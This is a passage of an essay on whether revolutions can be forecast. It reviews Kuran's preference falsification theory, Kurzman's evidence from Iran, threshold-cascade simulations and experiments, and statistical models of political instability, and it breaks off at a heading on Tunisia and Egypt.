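Historians of Iran had begun this argument before the symposium. Nikki Keddie opened it in 1992 in the journal *Contention*, whose articles on the subject later appeared in the book *Debating Revolutions*. Many writers had complained that American officials would have seen the Iranian revolution coming if they had found out what Iranians were thinking. Keddie (1995), in *Can Revolutions be Predicted*, agreed that the officials were ignorant but doubted that better information would have helped. Many American scholars of modern Iran were doing research there in the 1970s, and none predicted anything like the revolution that occurred.

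This comparison is better evidence than most in the debate because it separates ignorance of the country from the difficulty of the forecast. It shows that living in Iran and knowing it well was not enough to foresee the revolution. But Iranians had reason to be careful with any foreigner who asked about the Shah, whether a scholar or an official. The scholars were also not trying to forecast revolutions, and nobody had asked them to estimate the probability of one.

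Keddie thought historians could nevertheless explain the revolution afterwards. She compared them to meteorologists, who cannot predict a hurricane far in advance but could, with enough information, trace it back to its calmer beginnings. She argued that historians could also trace a revolution back and find out why it happened in one country and not in others.

Revolutions are only partly comparable to the weather. Meteorologists know the physical laws that turn a small disturbance into a storm, and they have records of thousands of disturbances that never became storms. A historian who traces the Iranian revolution back to a protest in 1977 has identified one of the steps that led to it, but similar protests elsewhere did not lead to revolutions.

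The sociologist Jack Goldstone disagreed with Keddie in *Predicting Revolutions*, where he argued that scholars could and should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989 to 1991. They failed, he thought, because experts on the region had not worked with experts on revolution. Chazel summarised the three conditions that Goldstone would have had them look for:

- The state is losing control of its resources and its ability to make people obey.
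- Members of the elite are turning away from the state and competing fiercely with one another.
- A large part of the population is ready to join protests.

A country that moves from having none of these to having all three is moving towards a revolutionary situation. Chazel accepted this, but replied that it is still too uncertain whether people will mobilise. Kuran's theory explains why. Outsiders can observe budgets and quarrels among ministers, but people who are ready to protest have strong reasons to hide it. Goldstone's list is therefore most useful for its first two conditions, and a forecaster who relied on those two would raise many false alarms. Kuran had made a related point in 1992 in *Explanatory Success Does Not Imply Predictive Power*, a review of Goldstone's work.

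Chazel concluded that sociologists should explain revolutions rather than try to predict them. He relied partly on the German sociologist Renate Mayntz, who had stressed thresholds, self-reinforcing processes and the way early events limit later ones. These are good reasons to distrust precise forecasts, but they don't show that rough estimates of risk are worthless. The accuracy of such estimates has to be measured, and it can vary by period. *The Future is a Moving Target*, for example, found that the accuracy of one well-known statistical model of instability peaked between 1995 and 2004.

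Observers also predict revolutions that do not happen, as they did after failing to foresee Iran's. Keddie (2012), in *Arab and Iranian Revolts 1979–2011*, recalled that many outside commentators expected movements like Iran's to succeed elsewhere in the Middle East soon after 1979. Major movements arose only among Shia Muslims, and governments soon suppressed them.

### What would count against Kuran's claim

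Kuran claimed that some revolutions would inevitably come as surprises, not that all of them would, so a single correct forecast does not refute him. A correct forecast may also be luck. If 1,000 writers each picked one of 100 countries at random, and one of those countries then had a revolution, about ten writers would have picked it. Journalists would interview those ten rather than the writers who guessed wrong.

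A long record of forecasts could count against Kuran's claim. Suppose forecasters published a probability of revolution for every country each January. The claim would be wrong in any sense that matters if, over the next few decades, most revolutions happened in countries to which they had given at least a 50 percent chance for that year, and at least half of those warnings came true. The second condition is essential because forecasters who warned about 60 countries every year would miss few revolutions, but their warnings would be useless.

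Failed forecasts would support Kuran's claim that revolutions are surprising, but not his explanation of why. Forecasters might also fail because they were careless, or because they sympathised with the regime, as Collins thought some world-systems theorists did. To test the explanation, researchers would need to check whether forecasts are worse where speaking out is more dangerous. This would be hard because the most repressive countries may also have the fewest revolutions to forecast.

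This kind of test has a precedent in economics. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky described a model of financial crises that he saw as complementing Kuran's work. In the model, investors have private information about how much risk they can bear, so the better economic conditions are now, the less anyone knows about how likely a future crisis is. Pepinsky found that the data supported this. A theory of why people cannot predict something can therefore still yield predictions about when their ignorance will be greatest.

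Kuran gave an easily tested version of his claim in an interview with Yascha Mounk, saying that if people's preferences "were written on their foreheads", we would have no trouble seeing that they were about to overthrow the Romanovs. This is a stronger claim than his theory supports. In Granovetter's two crowds, an observer could know everyone's preferences and still miss the one threshold that determines whether there is a riot or just a broken window. A surprise revolution in a country with honest and accurate polls would be evidence against Kuran's remark, but not against the threshold model.

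In the same interview, Kuran listed Brexit and the election of Donald Trump among the surprises that preference falsification helps to explain. Both were secret ballots that followed months of anonymous polling. Polls before the British referendum were close, so an ordinary polling error was enough to produce a surprise. An explanation that applies to both the fall of the Tsar and a 52 to 48 percent vote in a democracy may be too broad.

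The same worry applies to revolutions. If a quiet country has a revolution, supporters of Kuran's theory can say that people were hiding their discontent, and if it stays quiet, they can say that the discontent was too weak or that the right spark never came. Kuran's theory is thus open to a problem he had described himself in 1989, when he remarked that after a revolution, almost any writer "with a modicum of imagination" could explain it in line with almost any social theory. Mayntz quoted the philosopher William James making a similar point, that the past is large enough to contain reasons for every imaginable future.

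Kuran held rival theories to a stricter standard. He argued that if Marx's best-known theory were right, all the European countries that industrialised early would have had communist revolutions by the early twentieth century, and the first successful one would not have come in semi-feudal Russia. Marx's theory failed this test because it was definite enough to be wrong about particular countries. Kuran's model does not specify where revolutions should occur, and nobody can work that out without measuring private preferences and incentives. He also reported Gordon Tullock's observation that very inefficient regimes, such as those in Albania and North Korea, tend to survive indefinitely while the elite stays united. Albania's communists lost power within three years. Tullock's supporters could reply that the elite must have split, but it is easy to defend a theory this way when it depends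 on a condition that nobody measures beforehand.

Parts of Kuran's theory can be tested, however. It depends on people being more willing to protest when they expect others to. Surveys of a Dutch union campaign in the 1970s, the West German movement against nuclear power in the 1980s and the East German revolution all found this pattern. The evidence is not conclusive, since enthusiasts may both protest more and expect larger crowds. But the surveys could have found the reverse, with many people staying at home because they thought the movement would win without them.

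Researchers can also make the theory more exact. Lustick and Miodownik (2019) turned it into a computer simulation in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, and to do so they had to specify details that Kuran had left open. A more exact version rules out more outcomes, so it is easier to prove wrong.

### Kurzman's evidence from Iran

Everyone in the symposium agreed that scholars should try to explain revolutions. The sociologist Charles Kurzman doubted even this in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2004). He drew on his own interviews with Iranians who took part in the revolution of 1979, other researchers' interviews with workers and peasants, memoirs, newspapers from the time, and reports by the Shah's secret police. The newspapers and police reports are especially valuable because their writers did not yet know the outcome.

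Kurzman found that confusion dominated people's experience. He defined confusion as sensing that the rules have suddenly changed and no longer knowing what to expect, unlike ordinary uncertainty about which team will win a match with fixed rules. The writer Mahmud Golabdareh'i described a night when his brother warned the family that soldiers would shoot at crowds from rooftops and helicopters the next day. His mother wept, and he could not sleep. A few days before the monarchy fell in February 1979, a newspaper columnist was still asking whether the government would resign or fight.

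Experienced politicians were no better informed. In October 1978 the liberal opposition leader Mehdi Bazargan visited Khomeini near Paris and urged him to accept the Shah's offer of free parliamentary elections the following summer. Khomeini refused and insisted that the revolution would soon succeed completely. Bazargan marvelled at his certainty, but Kurzman thought it might have been religious resignation rather than a forecast. That December a visitor asked Khomeini what would happen if the army kept killing people, and he answered that their duty was to struggle and the result was with God. His representatives in Tehran kept no minutes until the revolution had won, because they still feared the regime.

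In this situation people decided what to do largely by guessing what others would do. They questioned relatives, friends and strangers, and a secret police report from November 1978 noted that "everyone is asking everyone what is going to happen". A worker at a cement factory said he spoke up once he "was certain that the people were not for the shah". His account fits Kuran's theory closely, as he seems to have already held his opinion and waited to express it until he believed others shared it.

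Other evidence fits Kuran's account less well. He had argued that the Shah's reforms helped cause the revolution by making opposition safer. Kurzman found that a few liberals, and Khomeini in one speech, mentioned new opportunities for protest in 1977. After the Shah cracked down that November, such remarks disappeared from the record. Yet the movement grew into a general strike during 1978, while people still feared repression. Kuran could reply that large crowds made each protester safer even if the government had not softened, but then the reforms would explain less than he thought.

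### Hidden thresholds and unformed ones

Kurzman disagreed with Kuran mainly about what changed in 1978. In Kuran's account, people who had long disliked the Shah stopped hiding it. Kurzman argued that many people had not wanted to overthrow the Shah until the revolution was under way. Bazargan still favoured a constitutional monarchy in early September 1978, and said he did not believe religious scholars could run a government. By the end of October he had joined Khomeini. A man in Tehran told a newspaper that his wife had become an Islamist activist, though a year earlier her biggest problem had been the clothes she ordered from London.

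Kurzman imagined a pollster in 1977 asking Iranians whether they supported protest, how large a protest would have to be before they joined, and whether they expected one that large. Most would have refused to answer out of fear, as Kuran would expect. But Kurzman thought that even perfectly honest people could not have answered the second question, and he could not answer it for himself, though he studied revolutions for a living. The Iranians had no idea what a nationwide uprising would be like, which side their relatives would take, or whether they would trust a friend who whispered that everyone would be there.

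An outsider may not know people's thresholds either because people conceal them or because they form them only when the moment comes. In the first case, a pollster who won their complete trust could predict the cascade. In the second, even someone who could read their minds the night before could only estimate the probability of a cascade, as with Granovetter's randomly formed crowds.

Kuran has a good reply to some of Kurzman's examples. Bazargan may have kept his doubts about clerical rule and joined Khomeini because Khomeini was winning. If so, his private preference was unchanged and he had begun to falsify it in the other direction. The woman with the London clothes may have become religious, or may have been conforming to her neighbours. Anonymous interviews with the same people before and during the uprising could have distinguished conversion from pretence, but no one was able to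 conduct them in Iran.

Kuran can also accept that some people really changed their minds. His 1989 model allows private preferences to shift, and he counted changing them among a revolutionary leader's tasks. A wave of conversions in 1978 would move Iran from something like society A towards society B or C while the revolution was in progress.

This reply supports Kuran's claim that revolutions will surprise people, because conversions during an uprising make the outcome even harder to foresee. But it weakens his explanation, because it means that people can be surprised even when no one has hidden anything. Safer and more trustworthy polls would improve forecasts a great deal if people are mainly hiding their thresholds, but much less if they have yet to form them.

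### Whether confusion rules out explanation

Kurzman rejected Keddie's separation of explanation from prediction. He argued that to explain an event is to predict it retroactively, by claiming that anyone who had known certain facts at the time would have expected it. He then asked why, if those facts were enough to bring down the Shah, Iranians were so unsure what would happen. The outcome seemed to be the only important thing that outside observers knew and the participants had not known.

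Kurzman tested the usual explanations of the Iranian revolution against what participants reported. Some scholars credit the network of mosques, which gave the opposition places to organise. But radicals complained at the time that leading clerics deferred to the regime and chased protesters away, and the revolutionaries gained control of most mosques only as the movement grew. Others blame inflation and the end of the oil boom, but construction workers who had recently moved to the cities were not especially active, though they were among the people hurt most by the economic turmoil. Kurzman suggested that no new explanation would do any better. He proposed an "anti-explanation" instead, in which scholars describe the confusion and give up on retroactive prediction.

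His criticisms of particular theories are stronger than this general conclusion. People can be confused about an event that has definite causes. Nobody in Granovetter's crowd of 100 knows the others' thresholds, so they may all be bewildered as the riot grows, but the thresholds still fully explain the riot. A cause can also be important without making its effect likely. If the Shah's indecision raised the chance of a revolution in 1978 from 1 percent to 10 percent, it was a major cause, but Iranians were still right to doubt that a revolution would come.

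Kurzman discussed a case in which participants overlooked an important cause. Black students who held sit-ins against segregation in the United States in the early 1960s described the movement as a fever that came from nowhere. The sociologist Francesca Polletta showed that activists had organised extensively beforehand, and that the story of spontaneity helped to attract recruits. Kurzman replied that the more sharply an event breaks with routine, the more consciously people decide what to do, and the less likely they are to be following a pattern without noticing. This is plausible for the decision to march, but less so for everything that shaped it, such as which neighbours happened to have marched the day before.

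If people form their thresholds only on the day, however, a historian could use thresholds to explain why many Iranians were open to joining, but not why enough of them did. Kurzman acknowledged that he had studied only one revolution closely and that others would have to test his ideas on more cases. He also limited his claims to events outside normal experience. He thought he could say which causes would bring him to a march in Washington and how many other marchers he would want there, because he knew what such marches were like. If he is right, pollsters should be able to measure thresholds best in countries where people protest often.

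## Simulations and laboratory tests of cascades since 2000

The Iranian revolution happened only once, so even a historian who knew what every Iranian wanted could not say whether the same people, starting again in January 1978, would have overthrown the Shah a second time. In simulations and experiments, researchers can run the same small society many times, with preferences or thresholds they have measured or chosen, and see how often the outcome differs. Because the researchers already know these preferences or thresholds, concealment cannot explain any variation that remains.

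### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered each of them 48 pop songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to the songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each. These participants could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the most downloaded songs appeared at the top of a list.

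The people who saw no download counts chose without influence, much as voters do in a secret ballot, so their downloads measured private preferences. These preferences only partly determined which songs succeeded in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts, quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, recalled a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another.

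Some of this variation was due to chance, because the typical participant listened to one song and downloaded nothing, and each world in the first experiment produced only about 17 downloads per song. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues made the uninfluenced group twice as large as a world and split it at random into two halves. They compared the songs' shares of downloads in each half and repeated this 1,000 times. The shares differed more between worlds than between halves, and the difference between worlds was larger still when the songs were ranked by popularity. The extra unpredictability must therefore have come from people reacting to one another, and more information about the songs or the listeners could not have removed it.

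So a cascade can surprise people even when they have not hidden their preferences. The experiment also reproduced, on a small scale, the apparent inevitability that Kuran described. Someone who saw only one world would find that its listeners largely agreed on which songs were good. To that observer, "the characteristics of success will seem predictable in retrospect". In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers inverted the popularity counts. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

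However, downloading a song carries no risk, and choosing among 48 songs is unlike deciding whether to confront the police. The outcomes were also partly predictable. Someone who had seen the uninfluenced group's choices could not have named the winner in each world, but would have done much better than chance.

### Crowds that follow their thresholds imperfectly

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, returned to the crowd that Granovetter had found hardest to predict. Its thresholds are normally distributed, with a mean of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 12.2, the value at which the equilibrium jumps from about six rioters to nearly 100. Macy and Evtushenko drew thresholds for 100 groups of 100 people from this distribution and ran a cascade in each.

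About a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone, and the rest failed. The standard deviation of the outcomes was 42 percentage points, out of a possible 50. Someone who knew the distribution exactly could have predicted only that a group had about a one in four chance of a full-scale riot.

In these groups, as in Granovetter's, everyone obeyed their threshold without fail. Macy and Evtushenko then let people make mistakes. A person with threshold T, in a group where L percent are already taking part, now joined with probability

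p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L))).

A person joins half the time when their threshold has just been reached, 12 percent of the time when it is still 10 points away, and about once in 400 chances when it is 30 points away. People can also drop out again, which Granovetter did not allow. On average, they act against their thresholds about 3 percent of the time.

Surprisingly, mistakes made the larger groups easier to predict. Virtually all the groups reached full participation within 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 needed only 10 steps, although with fixed thresholds they had been as unpredictable as groups of 100. Groups of ten remained hard to predict. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of their outcomes was 21 points with mistakes and 27 without.

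Mistakes help cascades spread partly by restarting those that have stalled. If nobody's threshold is low enough for them to join next, someone with a slightly higher threshold may join by mistake, and a large group has more people who might.

Mistakes also have the same average effect as a wider spread of thresholds. With mistakes of this size, a crowd behaves roughly as if the standard deviation of its thresholds were 15 instead of 12.2, which is well past the point where participation jumps to nearly 100. Macy and Evtushenko's groups therefore became predictable largely because the mistakes had moved them away from that point. Mistakes made the outcome only modestly easier to predict in crowds with evenly spread thresholds and one randomly placed gap, which have no such point.

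The edge remains, but mistakes move it from a mean threshold of 25 to roughly 29 if the standard deviation of the thresholds stays at 12.2. Macy and Evtushenko also found a new region of unpredictability among groups with less interest in acting. These groups reliably did nothing when thresholds were fixed, because they had too few instigators, but with mistakes somebody occasionally acted out of character and set off a cascade. Macy and Evtushenko called this "spontaneous instigation" and suggested that it might explain surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

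In their simulations, mistakes never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. They inferred that when a protest unexpectedly fails, the reason is more likely to be who happened to be in the crowd, whereas an unexpected success is more likely to result from somebody behaving unusually.

These results weaken the argument that tiny differences make revolutions unpredictable. In Kuran's ten-person society, changing one person's threshold can determine whether a revolution happens. A country is more like Macy and Evtushenko's groups of 1,000, in which one missing threshold rarely stops a cascade for long because somebody soon acts before enough others have.

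But in the simulation, a person who joins too early can go home at the next step without penalty, whereas under a dictatorship that person may be in prison, and the arrest may frighten others. The steps also have no fixed length. If each one were a weekly demonstration, 25 of them would take almost half a year, giving the government time to respond.

Concealment remains as serious a problem as before. Macy and Evtushenko knew the distribution of thresholds because they had chosen it. An observer of a country where people hide their views does not know whether the average threshold is 25 percent, which makes a full cascade almost certain in their simulation, or 60 percent, which makes one extremely unlikely.

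### Chance in large populations

In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, Fontanari (2026) derived the probability that a cascade started by one instigator stops at any given size. The result shows more exactly how the role of chance depends on population size.

In Granovetter's crowd of 100, exactly one person has each threshold, and everyone riots. If the thresholds of the 99 people other than the instigator are instead drawn at random from an even spread, the formula gives a chance of exactly 1 in 100 that everyone riots, and on average only about 12 people take part. In a population of a million, the chance of a complete cascade is one in a million, and the average is about 1,250 people, or 0.1 percent. One instigator is therefore very unlikely to bring out a whole country with evenly spread thresholds, even though the average threshold there is the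 same as in the crowd where everyone riots.

In *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, a second paper from 2026, Fontanari examined large cascades in populations where they would normally fail. The probability of such a cascade shrinks exponentially as the population grows. If it were 1 percent in a group of 1,000, it would be only about 0.01 percent in a group of 2,000. The first paper had concluded that in a very large population, only the number of people with low enough thresholds matters. The second corrected this by showing that the thresholds must also be spaced so that somebody is ready to join at every stage, which can be as unlikely as finding enough willing people.

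Organised movements usually start with more than one person, so Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations*, began with a block of committed activists. In their main example, everyone else's thresholds cluster around 50 percent. In a very large population, everyone joins if the activists make up more than a ninth (11.1 percent) of the people. With a smaller share, the movement stalls before it reaches a quarter of the population.

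At exactly a ninth, chance decides. About half the populations stall near 25 percent and the other half go all the way, and this remains true however large the population becomes. But the range in which chance matters gets narrower. By their formula, the probability of a complete cascade rises from 10 to 90 percent over a range of about 1 percentage point in a population of 10,000, and about 0.1 points in a population of a million. (The formula becomes accurate only slowly as populations grow, so these widths are approximate.)

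An ordinary poll could not measure the activists' share that precisely. So in a large country, not knowing the thresholds would hinder a forecaster far more than chance events during the cascade would.

This conclusion depends on people's quirks being independent, so that they largely cancel out in a big population. A massacre, a rise in bread prices or a false rumour on the evening news affects millions of people at once, so its effects don't cancel out and can upset a forecast even when the population is large. In Granovetter's crowd with a mean threshold of 25, a shock that raised everyone's threshold by one point would hold participation to about 3 percent, even in the largest population. A shock that lowered everyone's threshold by one point would bring out nearly everyone.

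### Whom people can see

In all these models, everyone knows how many people are taking part, which citizens of a dictatorship rarely do. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, by Ian Lustick and Dan Miodownik, examines this limited knowledge in a simulation of Kuran's theory. They gave each simulated citizen a "zone of knowledge", the part of the population whose behaviour that citizen could see, and varied its size for people who were more or less inclined to speak out.

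With some refinements that the researchers considered reasonable but crucial, Kuran's theory produced a familiar pattern of rare cascades that swept through the population when they happened. How much people knew about one another strongly affected the chance of a cascade. Early followers mattered most, and differences in how far they could see affected the likelihood and reach of a cascade considerably more than the first movers did.

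The simulation supports Kuran's claim that hidden preferences can produce long periods of calm and occasional collapses. It does not show how often to expect real governments to fall, because the frequency depends on settings the researchers chose. It also shows that a forecaster would need to know whom people can observe, as well as their thresholds. Two countries with identical thresholds could behave differently if people in one see only their neighbours while people in the other can watch the capital on television.

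Because early followers matter, it is also harder to judge how likely a country is to revolt by looking at its dissidents. The people who would join next usually live as ordinary citizens until they see the dissidents protest.

### Predicting change in the laboratory

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested whether a threshold model could predict how real people behave. They divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In each round, a computer paired the students at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue. Over time, a growing number of students earned more from green, until nearly all would have been better off if their whole society had switched.

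Switching first was expensive. A student whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the society chose that other colour. The researchers could therefore calculate each society's tipping point, the share of green choices above which even students who thought their own choice influenced nobody would do better to switch. If b is the extra reward for choosing one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty, then

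tipping point = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

The tipping point is 30 percent when b is 40 percent of p, and 43 percent when b is 14 percent of p.

Somebody has to switch before the tipping point for a society to reach it. Students might do this if they believed it would bring the change forward. If γ is the number of rounds by which a student expects to speed things up, that student's threshold is

0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p.

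In a society with a tipping point of 30 percent, someone who expects to bring the change forward by two rounds has a threshold of −10 percent and will switch alone. In a society with a tipping point of 43 percent, the same person waits until 29 percent of the others have switched. Under plausible assumptions about γ, the model predicted that societies with tipping points below 35 percent would change and that those with tipping points well above 35 percent would stay with blue.

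The students behaved much as predicted in the first four of the nine versions of the experiment:

| Version | Tipping point | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher reward for change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
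| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. Andreoni and colleagues had estimated the distribution of γ partly from the students' behaviour, but the model also predicted well when they estimated the distribution from half of the versions and tested the model on the others. It also correctly predicted the outcome for every group in an earlier experiment on social conventions by Damon Centola and colleagues.

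This is strong evidence that people can forecast a cascade when they know the incentives. But the researchers judged each society by its last five rounds, so they showed that they could predict whether it would change, not when.

The other 30 societies all had a tipping point of 43 percent, like the six in the basic version that never changed, yet 16 of them switched to green. Andreoni and colleagues attributed this to changes in what students expected of one another, and inferred the size of those changes from the results. A forecaster who knew only the rewards and penalties would have predicted no change and been wrong more than half the time. In two of these versions, exactly three of the six societies switched, so even someone who knew which version a society was playing could have predicted its outcome no better than chance.

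The poll had the largest effect. In round 14, when most students were likely to prefer green, it let them say which colour they wanted. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' later account on VoxEU, reports that the poll and the public information together changed 10 of 12 societies, not 9. Students already knew how quickly preferences were shifting, so besides informing them, the poll probably gave everyone a reason to expect the others to move at the same time. An honest poll in a dictatorship could have a similar effect, which would endanger the government as well as help forecasters.

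Faster feedback on what others were doing did not help. Students who received it tried to start a change less often than those in the basic version, perhaps because they saw at once that nearly everyone was still choosing blue. When people's visible behaviour is a product of conformity, seeing more of it can discourage others from starting a change.

The students who set their own penalties also kept them high and raised them over time, even though lower penalties would have made it easier to switch to a colour that most of them preferred. Andreoni and colleagues thought the students wanted to avoid the cost of a messy transition. Ordinary people can thus help to enforce a rule they want abandoned, and an observer would easily mistake them for its supporters.

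The experiment did not test whether anyone can predict a cascade among people who are hiding their preferences. The researchers told the students how preferences were changing, so that false beliefs about those preferences could not be the reason they stuck with blue. The researchers also set the rewards and penalties. Nobody has comparable information about a real country, where people might lose their jobs or be shot, and disagree about how likely either is.

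No one should apply the 35 percent figure to a real country either. It is the highest tipping point that these societies were likely to reach without help, and it depends on how the students were paid and what they believed. Experiments on conventions instead test how large a committed minority must be to change everyone's behaviour. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that the required share is typically 20 to 30 percent, but varies with who is connected to whom and how much people remember of past encounters.

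### The same conditions, different equilibria

The poll moved five of the six societies from one equilibrium to another by changing what students expected of one another, without changing what they earned. Bueno de Mesquita's model explains why such a change in expectations could cause forecasts based on a country's economy, grievances or military strength to fail.

In his model, a person joins a revolution if the chance of success times the gain from having taken part in a successful one is at least the cost of joining. Suppose the gain is 10 and the cost is 2. The person joins if the chance of success is at least 20 percent. But if everyone is sure that nobody else will join, they all put the chance at zero and stay home. This equilibrium exists in the model no matter how much people hate the government. If an economic crisis doubles the gain to 20, people need only a 10 percent chance,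 but those who expect nobody else to join still put the chance at zero.

In a second country with the same gains and costs, people may expect others to join if there are signs that the regime is unpopular enough. The crisis matters there because it makes more people willing to take the risk for a modest chance of success. Until such signs appear, however, the second country may be just as quiet as the first. Bueno de Mesquita thought that history and culture probably determine which equilibrium a society is in, and pointed out that researchers cannot observe it.

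He used this to defend theories that trace revolutions to economic and political conditions. Critics had objected that these conditions occur far more often than revolutions do. The defence is sound, but it makes such theories harder to refute, because their supporters can say that any country that stayed calm in a crisis was in the other equilibrium.

Suppose 20 countries suffer equally severe crises. In 5 of them, people are ready to join a revolt if others do, and each of these countries has a 20 percent chance of revolution that year. In the other 15, the chance is zero. On average there will be one revolution, so a forecaster who cannot tell the two groups apart should give every country a 5 percent chance. Over many years those forecasts would be calibrated, meaning that revolutions would follow 5 percent of them, but they would never identify the five countries at risk.

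## Statistical forecasts of unrest and the Arab uprisings of 2011

Forecasters cannot observe which equilibrium a country is in, but they can look for features that countries shared shortly before they became unstable. In January 2010, *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, reported that four such features identified most countries heading for serious instability two years ahead. Jack Goldstone was the sociologist who had told Nikki Keddie that scholars should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989. The CIA funded the research through the Political Instability Task Force. Less than a year after the article appeared, uprisings that surprised most specialists began to spread through the Arab world.

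### Four warning signs

Goldstone and colleagues collected data on every country with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. They counted 141 episodes of instability, including civil wars, genocides, coups against democracies and radical takeovers like Iran's in 1979. An episode began in only 1.9 percent of about 7,500 country-years (one country in one year).

Kuran had compared his choice of revolutions to medical research on heart attacks. Such research also examines healthy people. Goldstone and colleagues similarly matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three randomly chosen stable cases from the same region and year. For an African country that became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared its condition in 1967 with that of three African countries that stayed calm from 1965 to 1971.

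They tested a large number of possible causes and kept four: the type of regime, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and official discrimination.

| Warning sign | Compared with | Odds of instability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
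| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries | Conflict in fewer than four | 22 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low infant mortality (25th percentile) | 6.6 |
| State discrimination against a minority | No such discrimination | 1.9 |

Factionalism here means winner-take-all politics between hostile blocs, as in Thailand before the military coup of 2006. Inequality, ethnic diversity and dependence on oil made no significant difference once the model included the four warning signs.

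The new model correctly classified about 80 percent of the outbreaks and 82 percent of the calm cases. It missed an average of 21 outbreaks. In the same data, an influential model of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin, which relies on factors such as income, population and mountainous terrain, missed an average of 32.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the ratings behind "factionalism" already take some political violence into account, so the model might partly be using conflict to predict conflict. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, factionalism remained just as strong a predictor.

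This result makes the model hard to use for predicting the revolutions Kuran wrote about. Its strongest warning sign is factional politics, in which rival blocs openly say what they want and bring crowds into the streets. People in those countries have relatively little need to hide their views. Full autocracies, where people have the most reason to hide them, are among the safest countries in the model. That may be correct on average, but when a full autocracy does fall, its estimated risk will usually have been low.

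Goldstone and colleagues did not count transitions to democracy as instability if fewer than 1,000 people died. Of the six East European countries whose communist parties lost their monopoly on power in 1989, only Romania is on their list of cases for that year. A model could therefore have an excellent score on this list without having predicted the fall of the East German government.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

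Uprisings are so rare that a model that is right 80 percent of the time will give far more false alarms than correct warnings, because even a small error rate adds up across the many quiet countries.

Suppose that 1 percent of countries have an uprising in a given year. A model catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 country-years there are 100 uprisings, and the model flags 80 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 quiet country-years. The share of flagged cases in which an uprising occurs is

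80 / (80 + 1,980) ≈ 0.039, or about 4 percent.

With 160 countries, the model would issue about 33 warnings a year, and one or two of those countries would have an uprising. For at least half of the warnings to come true, it would have to flag no more than about 0.8 percent of quiet countries, instead of 20 percent.

The warnings are still informative, because a flagged country has about a 4 percent chance of an uprising, compared with 0.25 percent for an unflagged one. A foreign ministry could reasonably update its evacuation plans for all 33 flagged countries, but it would be foolish to tell their governments that they were about to fall.

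Goldstone and colleagues got similar results in their own test. They imagined an analyst who ranked the world's countries by risk each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data, and treated a place in the top fifth as a warning.

| | Instability began | No instability began | Share in which it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 | 7% |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

The analyst would have caught 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but 93 percent of the warnings would have been false alarms. The article also reports that instability followed in 87 percent of the highest-risk tenth of cases in the matched sample, where a quarter of all cases were outbreaks. In the test on all countries, instability followed in only about 11 percent of the highest-risk tenth.

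Even this test was easier than real forecasting, because the imaginary analyst in 1995 used four warning signs that Goldstone and colleagues had chosen with data running to 2003. *The Future is a Moving Target* points out that the model performed best in the period they had used to test it. It did relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings were not the only reason. The factors that drive instability seem to change over time, so a model that fits one decade may fail in the next.

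### Ranking countries and dating events

Goldstone and colleagues also estimated how soon countries became unstable after entering the highest-risk tenth. Almost half did so within five years and nearly 70 percent within ten. These are roughly the figures we would expect if every country in the group had the same 11 percent risk each year, since

1 − 0.89⁵ ≈ 0.44 and 1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69.

The model could identify a group of high-risk countries, but there is little sign that it could predict the year of an outbreak. The "two-year lead" in the article means that the model used data from two years before each outbreak, not that it could predict in 1995 that a country would break down in 1997 rather than in 1996 or 1999. When the researchers used data from four years before each outbreak, accuracy fell only to 75 percent.

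The warning signs in Goldstone's model change slowly. A country with high infant mortality and warring neighbours this year will probably have both next year. Such facts can help explain why one country is more fragile than another, but not why a country breaks down on a particular day. The model was a large advance on Randall Collins's decades-wide forecast for the Soviet Union, because it covered every country and had a measured error rate. But it helped predict where unrest would occur, and Kuran had already conceded that forecasters could make progress on that.

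### Tunisia and Egypt

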